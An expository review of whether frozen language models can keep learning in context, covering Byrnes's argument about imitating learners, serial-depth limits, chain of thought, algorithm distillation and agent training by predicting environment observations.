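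Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in problems about fictional proteins, and with code they could closely approximate answers that have no exact formula. These models reach the right answer in a different way, by working through the calculation in writing.

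### What the result guarantees

The argument guarantees adaptation only to sources that were likely in training. If the network trained on the two biased coins sees a fair one, neither bias it learned fits. It becomes nearly certain that it is seeing the heads-biased coin whenever heads are ahead by a few flips, and the tails-biased coin whenever tails are. More evidence therefore makes its predictions worse, and after 100 flips its expected loss on the next one is about 1.16 nats, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.50.

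Real networks can do better than this on new problems, because they don't always converge to the best predictor for the exact mix of problems they were trained on. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on a fixed set of regression problems. When the set was small, a network's predictions were close to those of Bayesian inference that assumes only those problems can occur. Above a threshold of roughly 23,000 problems, they were close to those of ridge regression, a standard method that works for any problem of this kind. For a smaller network, the threshold was about 2,900.

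In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain such switches as a race between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises, decided by which learns faster. A network can later lose the ability to learn in context if training continues. The new problems in these experiments belonged to the same family as the old ones, so the results do not settle the separate dispute over whether a frozen network can keep learning in a wholly new field.

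The argument also doesn't require reward or exploration, because predictions don't affect how the coin lands and the network never has to decide what to observe. If it had to pay for each flip and choose between two coins, minimizing the next-token loss on recorded flips would not teach it which to choose. To train agents that act, Ortega and colleagues had to add either an expert's recommended actions or a reward. They also had to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, for the reason the prize-and-frog game illustrates.

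The network does not carry what it learns in one context into the next. After four heads it predicts heads with probability 0.90, but at the start of the next sequence it predicts 0.50 again. This reset was correct in training because every sequence used a newly chosen coin. If a user comes back the next day with the same coin, the network still starts from 0.50 unless its context includes the earlier flips.

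## The argument that a frozen network cannot imitate a learner

A network trained on sequences from two coins can identify which coin produced a new sequence without changing its weights, but it was trained on both coins. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this kind of learning can't go much further. In his view, a model that imitates a learner can reproduce what the learner knows at some moment, but not the process by which the learner then discovers new things.

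### The Atari player and its imitator

Byrnes's example is a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. It estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of making move $a$ in situation $s$. After each move it compares that estimate with the reward $r$ it received plus its best estimate for the new situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{error} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

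If the estimate was 2.0, the reward was 1, the best next estimate is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 0.35, and the program adjusts its weights slightly to raise the estimate. Each update depends on earlier ones because they set the weights the program uses to compute new estimates and choose its moves, and those moves determine what it sees next.

Suppose developers train a transformer by next-token prediction on the whole record of a Q-network improving over a million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it choose the moves. Byrnes denies that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in the record, though he doesn't deny that it could play as well as the Q-network did. The Q-network improves by changing its weights, but the frozen transformer can change only its activations, which would have to reproduce the effect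 of millions of weight changes in a different network with a different learning rule.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor could imitate a learner. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, considers every computable program, including the Q-network with its learning rule, and would converge on that program given enough data. But this takes unlimited computation. Training a transformer searches only among the functions that a forward pass, one run through the layers, can compute. With unlimited data it would at best find the one closest to the teacher, which might still not be close.

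One could instead use imitation to choose among learning algorithms that change their own weights. When an opponent suggested this, Byrnes agreed that it could work in principle, but such a system would no longer be a frozen network. He also thinks an open-ended search of this kind would take too much compute, because testing each candidate means running a large learning algorithm. Even ambitious searches have covered spaces of only about 100 bits, far less than the information in one such algorithm's source code.

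In an earlier exchange, Byrnes asked whether a transformer given only the records of AlphaZero's chess training from beginner to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then frozen, could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human player. One reply, using Go as its example, was that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's kind of search in writing. If a position takes about 1,000 tokens, a context of 200,000 tokens has room for 14 moves and 14 answers to each, or 196 positions. The model could use these to improve its estimate of the starting position. Byrnes had no particular objection, because the proposal included then training the model on the improved estimates, which changes the weights.

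### Information and knowledge

Byrnes thinks discussions of continual learning often confuse acquiring information with acquiring knowledge. An assistant that stores a user's favourite colour in a database has acquired information. Knowledge, in his sense, includes new concepts, the connections between them and ways of thinking with them. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a library of modern textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safe energy for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. He would need years of study before the library was any use to him.

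The corresponding test for a language model uses linear algebra. Developers would train a model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then put textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors are defined and explained in terms of one another, so almost any sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A human student has the same trouble at first, but her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she understands pages that once meant nothing to her.

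Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes wrote. He pointed to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that developers spend on pretraining data and models' trouble with unusual private software. Both fit his view, but they also fit the much weaker claim that models learn less efficiently from context than from training.

Readers also questioned the distinction. One noted that textbooks contain explanations and connections as well as facts. Another asked why an AI that finds its way around an unfamiliar codebase during an eight-hour task isn't learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimated would take a century of non-stop reading, could do such a task by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but the same reply could be made to almost any success. The distinction can be tested only if one decides in advance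 which concepts the model lacks, as in the linear-algebra experiment.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Byrnes bases his prediction mainly on the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. Information moves only upwards through them, so layer 4 at token 72 can't use what layer 7 computed at token 12. The network can work on many things at once, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take when each step needs the previous result. If understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication requires matrices, the network has to work through all three in order within those layers.

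This limit is called serial depth, and it hardly depends on the length of the context. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure it as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B with a context of $T$ tokens, they calculate that it is at most

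$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T.$$

That gives 11,522 for a context of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for one of 131,072, so making the context 128 times as long adds about 1 per cent. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different count in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in ordinary text, and reported that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

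One reader expressed the limit as a number of learning steps. In the constructions by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer performs about one step of gradient descent, so a network with $D$ layers can perform about $D$ steps. If a result can be reached only by taking every one of a million steps, a 64-layer network would fall short by a factor of more than 15,000.

Sometimes a step-by-step computation has a shortcut. A million coin flips reduce to a count of heads and tails because their order doesn't matter. Shortcuts can exist even when order matters. Suppose a machine has five states and each input moves it from one state to another. Each input can be written as a table showing where each state leads, and neighbouring tables can be merged in pairs. A million tables become one after 20 rounds of merging. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can recognise patterns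 produced by machines with finitely many states if they repeat a block of layers a number of times proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the context.

This trick needs a table entry for every state. A Q-network's state includes all its weights, so the tables would be impossibly large. Byrnes is therefore probably right that running such a learner is the only practical way to find out what it ends up learning. But he hasn't proved it, and a different learning procedure might reach equally good play in fewer steps.

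In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a version of the depth limit without relying on unproven conjectures. In their task, the prompt contains a series of lookup tables, and each lookup needs the previous answer. For example, one table might give a patient's doctor, the next the doctor's street and the next the street's postcode. They showed that a model with $L$ layers can't reliably do $L$ such lookups unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length $n$. A far narrower model can do them with $L+1$ layers. A single-layer model can also do them if it writes down each answer before looking up the next.

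The numbers in the theorem are too weak to apply to real models. It rules out only models for which the number of attention heads, times the size of each head, times the bits per number, is at most

$$n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

For two layers and a million tokens this is about 1.06, and every real model is far wider. The theorem shows that depth matters as prompts grow without limit, but it doesn't show that any existing model would fail to learn from a textbook. It also holds for transformers however they were trained, so it isn't specific to imitation.

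### Writing the steps down

The main reply to Byrnes was that models don't have to do everything in one pass. When a model writes a token, information from the top layer returns to the bottom, so a 64-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can pass information through up to 640,000 layers in sequence.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing $T$ intermediate steps, solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), intermediate steps add little to the range of problems a transformer can solve if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer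 can solve in polynomial time.

So serial depth puts no firm limit on a model that can write at length. Byrnes concedes that a model could use its context to emulate any computer, but considers this irrelevant in practice because the model could do so without understanding anything the emulated program had learned.

The number of tokens needed to write out a network's weights supports this argument. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. Writing out a small Q-network with a million 16-bit weights would take about 960,000 tokens, and doing so after each of a million updates would take nearly a trillion. To learn through the text it writes, a model would need a much more compact record, such as an explanation of a concept in words.

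Byrnes doubts that such notes would help, because they only add to the textbooks in the model's context, and each forward pass must still read everything "with fresh eyes" and produce a useful token. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed by the time she rereads them. If she could send them back to herself before the course, they wouldn't save her much work. He also imagines a long line of people from before linear algebra existed, each working on it for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because nobody can master the existing concepts and add to them within an hour.

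This answer needs more than the serial-depth argument. Notes help whenever they reduce the work left for the next pass. In the lookup task, each pass of the one-layer model also starts afresh, but the model still succeeds because only one easy lookup remains once it has written the doctor's name.

Notes could help in the same way with parts of linear algebra. A vector is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it. To check this for the vector $(1,1)$ and the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, a model can copy the definitions from the textbook and write

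$$2\cdot1+1\cdot1=3, \qquad 1\cdot1+2\cdot1=3.$$

The result, $(3,3)$, is three times $(1,1)$, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector. Each line requires only arithmetic, which a model trained without linear algebra could still know. Harder problems also require seeing which of many concepts might be useful before working through any of them. The model could fail there, depending on how much mathematical judgement can be broken into short written steps, which we can't determine from the theorems or the depth figures.

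Byrnes's main opponent in this exchange thought reinforcement learning could help. If developers reward a model for completing long tasks using its own notes, training favours notes that the model can use. The model might learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers, to explain a concept in several ways, and to notice when one explanation hasn't helped and try another. The opponent admitted that current models are bad at this, that pretraining might not produce the necessary circuitry, and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to get it.

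Byrnes extends his claim to reinforcement learning. He argues that however developers train the frozen network, it would still have to reproduce millions of steps of some other learning algorithm. But a model that writes useful notes doesn't have to copy another algorithm step by step, so his objection holds only if compact notes can't replace those steps.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its method for training models to use them is only a sketch and hasn't been tested. That is compatible with much of what Byrnes says. He allows that future models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute. He is concerned with what such a group might produce if sealed off for a century, such as whole new sciences.

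### Stored activations and recurrent designs

Another reply was that a frozen transformer has something like changing weights. The keys and values it stores for earlier tokens affect how it processes later ones, and in the regression example two stored pairs took the place of a learned weight. Similarly, after a model writes a good explanation of matrices, the activations stored at the end of that passage could hold a summary of the concept that the model uses when processing later tokens.

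The stored activations don't remove the depth limit, however. A conclusion that took 40 layers to reach is available to the early layers only if the model outputs it as text.

Within that limit, context can substitute for some weight changes. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats an optimized context as "fast" weights and the model's ordinary weights as "slow" ones. On reasoning tasks, training both together was up to three times as sample-efficient as using reinforcement learning on the slow weights alone, and it reached higher performance. This result doesn't show whether context can supply a whole field of concepts that the slow weights lack.

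A different design could remove the limit. One reader asked what would happen if the first layer could read the final layer's result for the previous token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026) describes a network that does this by combining the previous token's top-layer state with the new token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) describes one in which layers throughout the network can also read the outputs of later layers at the previous position. In such designs, the chain of dependent steps can grow with every token without reducing each intermediate result to a word.

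Other designs that look sequential don't escape the limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) groups Mamba, a network that carries a state from token to token, with ordinary transformers because both can process their whole input in parallel. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, raises the limit in proportion to the number of loops. Fortune (2026), following a report by The Information, described OpenAI's Astra model as using this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected that the company had limited the extent of the looping. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

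A recurrent network can come to understand a new subject even if its weights contain nothing about it. The reader who had asked about looking back pointed out that the weights need only contain the rule for learning, and the activations can come to hold the concepts. The coin network works this way. Another reader reported training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines. It saw 50 steps at a time in training, but kept learning until step 100 when tested. However, the strategy only requires tracking a few counts and averages, so copying it is far easier than copying a Q-network.

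Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network whose state holds a billion numbers could in principle reproduce another network's weight updates. But he doesn't believe training would find such a solution, and he expects running it would take orders of magnitude more compute than running the original learner. His objection to recurrent designs therefore rests on training and compute, and no longer on serial depth.

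### Three claims and how to refute them

When a reader asked whether his argument covered only base models, Byrnes replied that he had been "a bit sloppy" and had moved between several beliefs. They amount to three claims, about imitation learning, transformers and current post-trained models.

The claim about imitation learning is that a system trained on a learner's records and then frozen can't go on learning as its teacher would. Researchers could test this by training an imitator only on records from when a Q-network was still playing badly, then letting the imitator continue in the same game. If its score rose far above any in the records, through strategies absent from them, the claim would be false. Reaching the teacher's best recorded score more quickly wouldn't count, because the imitator could have learned the winning strategy from the records. Byrnes calls this an easy experiment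 and complains that he hasn't found it in the papers he read on algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on such records. If a recurrent imitator passed the test, it would refute this claim but not the one about transformers.

Byrnes claims that transformers can fluently use a large set of interrelated concepts only if nearly all of those concepts are in their weights. This would be false if a frozen transformer that had never encountered linear algebra could learn it from textbooks in its context and then solve problems that required new combinations of ideas. Failure would support Byrnes only if an equally large model whose training included linear algebra could solve the same problems, because otherwise the first model might have been too weak. Models trained only on old text can be used for an approximate version of this test.

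Byrnes also believes that current language models get their abilities predominantly from imitation, even after reinforcement learning. He says that he didn't argue for this and hasn't defined "predominantly", so the claim is too vague to refute as it stands. One more precise version is that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at choosing among things the base model could already do. Evidence against that version would be a large set of problems that a post-trained model solves regularly but its base model never solves, even after very many attempts.

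The practical version of the argument is that today's models can't build up new knowledge while in use. A released model with frozen weights would refute this if, over weeks of work, it developed a new set of concepts and used them to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A fresh copy should then be able to solve related new problems with the model's notes but not without them, and the notes shouldn't contain the answers. Recent AI mathematics is an obvious place to look.

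## What training on records of agents teaches

Byrnes's claim about imitation concerns networks that learn from the record of another system's learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind built such networks for *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). The learners they recorded included a deep Q-network, the kind of program in Byrnes's example.

### Algorithm distillation

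The method has two stages. First, a reinforcement learning algorithm practises many tasks from one family, starting from scratch on each. The researchers save the whole history of every run, from the first blind attempts to the point where the learner plays optimally. Then a transformer learns to predict the actions in these histories, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\bigl(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\bigr).$$

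Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that came before, including the rewards. This is next-token prediction with the loss computed only on the actions. Other learners produced all the data.

Learning to predict a learner's actions can teach a network to improve at new tasks, if its context covers several episodes. Suppose a learner chooses between two doors many times per episode, and its share of right choices rises by five points each episode, from 50 to 95 per cent. A network that sees only part of one episode can at best match the learner's current share. If the network sees several episodes, with shares of 60, 65 and 70 per cent, its best prediction for the next is 75 per cent. Suppose the network then chooses doors itself in a new task, where the rewards in its context show which door is right. After three episodes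 with those same shares, it chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time. Once that episode is in its context, it predicts 80 per cent for the next.

Laskin and colleagues think earlier imitation methods didn't produce improvement because the training records contained no learning, or because the contexts were too short to show any.

In one family of tasks, called Dark Room, an agent starts in the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has to find an invisible goal. It observes only its own coordinates and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. After 20 steps it returns to the centre and tries again. The researchers tested the trained transformer on new goals, starting with an empty context and keeping its weights frozen. It improved by trial and error, as it did in the other families, one of which used images from a three-dimensional maze. It also needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced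 its training data.

This goes beyond the coin-flip networks, which never had to decide what to observe. The histories contain a learner's exploration, so a network that imitates them explores too.

A test with ten slot machines and 100 plays gives some idea of what the network had learned. It had been trained on records of UCB, a standard rule that favours machines with a high average payout and machines it has rarely tried. During training, the odd-numbered machines were better 95 per cent of the time, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. The distilled network handled this reversal better than RL², a network trained by reinforcement learning to do well over a series of episodes. A network trained only on experts' plays did poorly with or without the reversal.

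### Did the network learn the solutions or the way of learning?

These results do not prove that the network learned how its teacher learns. Dark Room has only 81 squares, none more than eight moves from the start, and the histories show how to reach many of the possible goals. A network could therefore succeed by searching the grid until it finds the reward and then returning to that square. It would have copied the teacher's solutions and learned when to use each one, but not how the teacher found them.

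The transformer's greater efficiency fits this reading, because the Q-network starts each task with no information about the family, while the transformer was trained on many tasks from it. The short context fits too. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) note in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* that earlier work needed only two to four episodes of context, about 200 steps, for nearly optimal play. A Q-network's weights depend on its whole history, so a transformer given only 200 steps can't be reproducing the Q-network's updates and must be using some quicker method.

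The slot-machine result rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the network memorised which machines tend to win. But UCB and the strategy that the small recurrent imitator copied are both far simpler than a Q-network.

Byrnes's test, which uses histories that end early, could show whether the network has learned how the teacher improves or only the solutions. In the door example, suppose every history stops at 70 per cent right choices. The network's share should keep rising to 75 and 80 per cent if it has learned how the teacher improves, but stall near 70 if it has learned only the solutions. In the procedure Laskin and colleagues describe, each source learner trains until it reaches the optimal policy. No network can do better than that, so one that reaches the same level is consistent with both readings.

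Even if the network did outperform its teacher, we would have to check how. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists several later methods that change the histories, including one called noise distillation. We can create what looks like a learning history without any learning by adding random moves to a fixed player's play and gradually removing them. A network that learned to predict such a history might keep removing randomness after the history ends, and so beat every episode in its data. That would be denoising, as in the chess example, which is why Byrnes asks for strategies that the records lack.

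Beaussant and Mounsif extended the method to simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot has to run in a direction it can't observe, and in another, a mechanical arm has to push a cylinder to an unknown place. Their Mamba network beat a transformer of the same size in all four environments. With very long contexts, it was competitive with a leading method that learns through live interaction.

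They tested the networks on unseen tasks, but those tasks came from the same families as the training tasks. A new running direction lies between directions that the source learners had already mastered, so success doesn't require learning anything very unfamiliar. The comparison with other methods also can't settle whether a network passed its own teachers. The loss was not next-token prediction in the strict sense, because the actions were continuous and the researchers minimized the squared error. (The two are closely related, since squared error is what the log loss becomes if the network's prediction is a normal distribution of fixed width.)

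They found that training on random excerpts of the histories, instead of whole ones, sometimes made the learning worse or prevented it. Self-delusion is a possible cause, though they don't suggest it. In an excerpt from late in a history, the teacher walks straight to a goal it found before the excerpt began, so a network trained on such excerpts might later treat its own first steps as evidence of where the goal is.

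The survey calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable". It also notes that a network may learn to adapt to changes in the task or the reward if the histories include such changes. A network trained only on histories of learners pursuing fixed goals has no examples of a learner discovering that its goal has changed, which would be a serious gap in a system meant to keep learning for months.

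Algorithm distillation is good evidence that predicting actions can produce a network that explores and improves within a family of tasks while its weights stay frozen. Byrnes's claim is about improvement beyond anything in the records, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

### Predicting what the environment returns

An agent's record contains both observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the same training objective teaches a language model different things depending on which part of the record it covers. Predicting the next action from the history trains a policy, or rule for choosing actions, while predicting the next observation from the history and the action trains a model of how the environment behaves.

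*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models that act in text environments. Developers usually train such agents to imitate expert demonstrations. Experts seldom make mistakes, so the agent rarely sees what follows a bad action. For example, an agent learning to book flights sees successful bookings but not the error message that follows an invalid date.

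The researchers therefore went back to each situation in the demonstrations, tried other actions there and recorded what happened. They call this data early experience. Writing $s$ for a situation, $a$ for one of the alternative actions and $s'$ for what the environment returned, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

This is plain next-token prediction applied to the environment's response, and it needs no reward. The model trained first on these responses and then on the expert demonstrations, for the same total number of steps as a model that only imitated the experts.

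In principle, training on records of agents answers Sutton's premise that language models predict only what people would say. In a household simulator, the action "examine drawer 1" produced "Nothing happens." In a customer-service task, the model called a function by a slightly wrong name, and the environment returned a message that no such action existed. A model that predicts these responses is predicting what its environment will do. These environments are much simpler than the world Sutton has in mind, and people wrote the software that runs them. A language model simulates the customers in the service tasks.

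How far the data count as the model's own experience varied. In some environments the model proposed the extra actions, but in others the researchers drew them at random from a list of allowed ones. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent (for SearchQA, a score for overlap with the right answer):

| Environment | Who or what chose the extra actions | Imitation only | With next-state prediction |
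|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Random draw | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | Random draw | 54.7 | 57.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | All valid actions | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| BFCLv3 (using software functions) | The model | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | The model | 35.9 | 40.8 |
| SearchQA (questions that need searches) | The model | 41.0 | 44.3 |
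| WebShop (online shopping) | The model and random draw | 47.3 | 58.6 |

In the eighth environment, a set of web-browsing tasks called WebArena-Lite, the success rate rose from 4.9 to 8.5 per cent. Two other small models also improved in all eight environments, and gains across the three models ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 points. The gains don't look larger in environments where the model chose its own actions, though the environments differ too much for a firm comparison. Knowing the results of actions may matter more here than having chosen them.

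Some targets were summaries rather than raw observations. For the shopping tasks, the model learned to predict a summary of the next page. For the search tasks, predicting summaries of documents worked better than predicting whole documents, because much of the text had nothing to do with the query.

The extra training also improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the shopping tasks before training, and reinforcement learning alone raised its success rate to only 0.8 per cent, which fits Patel's point that reinforcement needs some initial successes to work with. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 80.5 per cent when it followed imitation alone, and to 91.4 per cent when it followed both next-state prediction and imitation.

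Zhang and colleagues also used the same data to train the model on explanations. The model compared the outcomes of the expert's action and the alternatives, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trained on the explanation and the action together. This produced larger gains on tasks that required careful reasoning, including 15 points on TravelPlanner. Seeing the outcomes evidently improved the explanations, because training on explanations written without them lowered the model's shopping success from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent.

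### An audit with false targets

Even with the same number of training steps, the extra data might cause the gains in some way other than by improving prediction, for example by getting the model used to the environment's vocabulary. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training models on wrong answers.

The main experiments used reinforcement learning instead of the plain next-token loss. Qwen2.5-7B read an account of a situation and an action, reasoned about it and wrote a prediction of the next observation. The model received a reward of 1 if its prediction was similar enough to the target and 0 otherwise. For ALFWorld, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had produced the actions and observations.

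In one version the targets were the true next observations. In another, the researchers shuffled them, so that each target was a real observation from the wrong place. In a third, a virtual coin flip decided the reward. None of the versions rewarded the model for completing a task. These are the results on ALFWorld, in per cent:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt, allowed actions listed | Success in one attempt, no list | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, allowed actions listed |
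|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 0.02 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 9.0 | 83.9 |
| Shuffled observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 14.5 | 83.2 |
| Random reward | 52.8 | 30.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 |

When the model was given a list of allowed actions, training on shuffled targets improved its single attempts about 89 per cent as much as training on true targets did, even though it made the model much worse at predicting. Training with random rewards improved them about 73 per cent as much. When the model had to compose its actions without a list, true targets gave the worst result of the three.

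Similarly, on ScienceWorld, training on true targets nearly doubled the share of correct predictions, from 36.7 to 71.7 per cent, but success in one attempt rose only from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent. The pattern also held on ALFWorld with a second training method, in which the model learned to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that could see the target.

The benefit of random rewards is surprising. If the reward ignores the answer, each answer is as likely to score above average as below, so on average the reward pushes the weights in no particular direction. The training also included a small bonus for varied output, which might explain part of the effect. The trained models got stuck less. After training with random rewards, the share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 24.7 to 1.9 per cent, and the share of actions that failed fell from 63 to about 20 per cent.

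Che and colleagues also looked at whether the models used their predictions to choose actions. At 710 decision points, the model with true targets preferred the real next observation to a false one much more strongly than the model with shuffled targets did, by 9.19 nats. But after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions. In one episode, the model with shuffled targets wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it anyway and completed the task.

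This result is a strong reason not to infer the cause of an improvement from a before-and-after comparison, but it is weaker evidence against early experience. The audited model could not at first carry out most of the actions it chose, so almost any training that made it less erratic could have helped. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the comparison model had already learned from experts how to act, and the same Qwen model completed 78.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks after imitation alone. That baseline probably already included much of the general benefit that the audit found.

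### Training policy and prediction together

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, ran a similar control against a better-trained baseline and got a different result. They trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks, and added a second loss on the observations that followed its actions. All the data came from that same model.

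On ALFWorld, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning alone and 77.9 per cent with the added prediction. It reached 72.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the pairs of actions and observations, and 69.8 per cent when they used random tokens as targets. In the shopping environment, shuffling removed nearly all of an eight-point gain. In both environments, the benefit depended mostly on learning what each action led to.

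The two studies may be compatible. Lu and colleagues' baseline would already have learned to avoid loops and failed actions through reinforcement learning on task success, so further gains would have come mainly from the content of the predictions. In the audit, the general effects were large enough to hide a modest contribution from the content.

But the loss that worked for Lu and colleagues was not next-token prediction. When they used the plain next-token loss for the observations, success fell below the baseline, to 68.5 per cent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 57.2 on WebShop. The likely reason is that observations contain a lot of text nobody could predict, such as product codes. If the model gives the recorded token a probability $p$, the next-token loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. The researchers replaced the loss with $1-p$ itself, which pushes with a strength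 of

$$p(1-p).$$

For a product code with a probability of 0.01, the push drops from 0.99 to about 0.01. The push weakens in the same way in Patel's comparison, where a model gets a reward for guessing the recorded token. Lu and colleagues also ignored any token that already had a probability above 0.2, to keep the model from memorising details.

The added prediction helped most when reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. On the shopping tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 4.0 to 62.2 per cent. The added prediction let the model learn from failed attempts too, because each one still showed what its actions did.

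### Where plain prediction helped and where it did not

Two other groups repeated next-observation prediction with the plain loss, as a baseline for their own methods. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took successful records from an existing collection, tried three further actions in each situation and trained models to predict the results. Each model then learned to imitate only 32 demonstrations. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prediction training lowered the success rate from 12.0 to 3.1 per cent on ALFWorld and from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent on WebShop. But after reinforcement learning, the model with prediction training had the higher success rate on both.

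In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of the method because no official code was available. They trained two models to predict observations before reinforcement learning, and compared the results with reinforcement learning alone in four environments. Single-attempt success was higher with the prediction training in three of the eight comparisons and lower in five.

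All these groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same two environments. The table gives success rates in per cent without and with next-observation prediction:

| Study | Other training in both versions | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Expert imitation | 78.1 → 82.8 | 51.6 → 56.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Expert imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 → 96.9 | 84.4 → 91.4 |
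| Cai and colleagues | Brief imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.6 → 86.7 | 70.6 → 73.2 |
| Ge and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 → 72.2 | 67.5 → 61.6 |
| Lu and colleagues, modified loss | Reinforcement learning | 77.6 → 80.6 | 66.5 → 70.5 |

The gains are mostly small but fairly consistent, and the one loss is in a study that used no expert demonstrations. Similarly, next-observation prediction did much worse on ALFWorld when Cai and colleagues left out the imitation stage. A model that has learned what actions do may still need examples of how to choose among them. This would also explain why the audited models made so little use of what they had learned to predict.

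Whether prediction helps also depends on the environment. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues trained a small model on records from four environments at once. Predicting raw observations raised its success on the laboratory tasks from 70.2 to 79.8 per cent, but lowered it on shopping from 94.5 to 83.0. Predicting summaries instead removed the loss on shopping but caused a large loss on the household tasks.

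These experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues found that their method still helped a 70-billion-parameter model with web browsing. This is some evidence that the benefit persists in larger models, but it doesn't show that the method would help the best models of late 2026.

### Choosing better targets

Cai and colleagues argue that the next observation is often the wrong thing to predict, because it may not contain the information the agent needs for its decision. An agent that opens a drawer observes what is inside, but its decision may depend on whether an object stays hot after leaving the microwave. In their method, the model lists three beliefs about the environment and three open questions. A search program finds relevant records from other episodes, and a larger model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The first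 model then trains on the resulting text.

The loss is again plain next-token prediction, but the targets now depend on this particular model's beliefs and gaps in knowledge. On the mixture of four environments, this training raised overall success from 61.1 to 69.3 per cent, while predicting raw observations lowered it to 59.6. The advantage remained when a 7-billion-parameter model answered its own questions, so the larger model was not essential. Automated judges rated only about 80 per cent of the answers as factually supported by the records.

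Ge and colleagues use the model's mistakes more directly. Their model attempts a task. When it fails, it identifies the step where it went wrong and writes a short note on what to do instead. The researchers reset the environment to that step, and the model tries again with the note in its context. They then use the next-token loss to train the model to choose the revised action without the note. *Cortex* defines a similar aim, which is to move what a helpful context provides into the weights.

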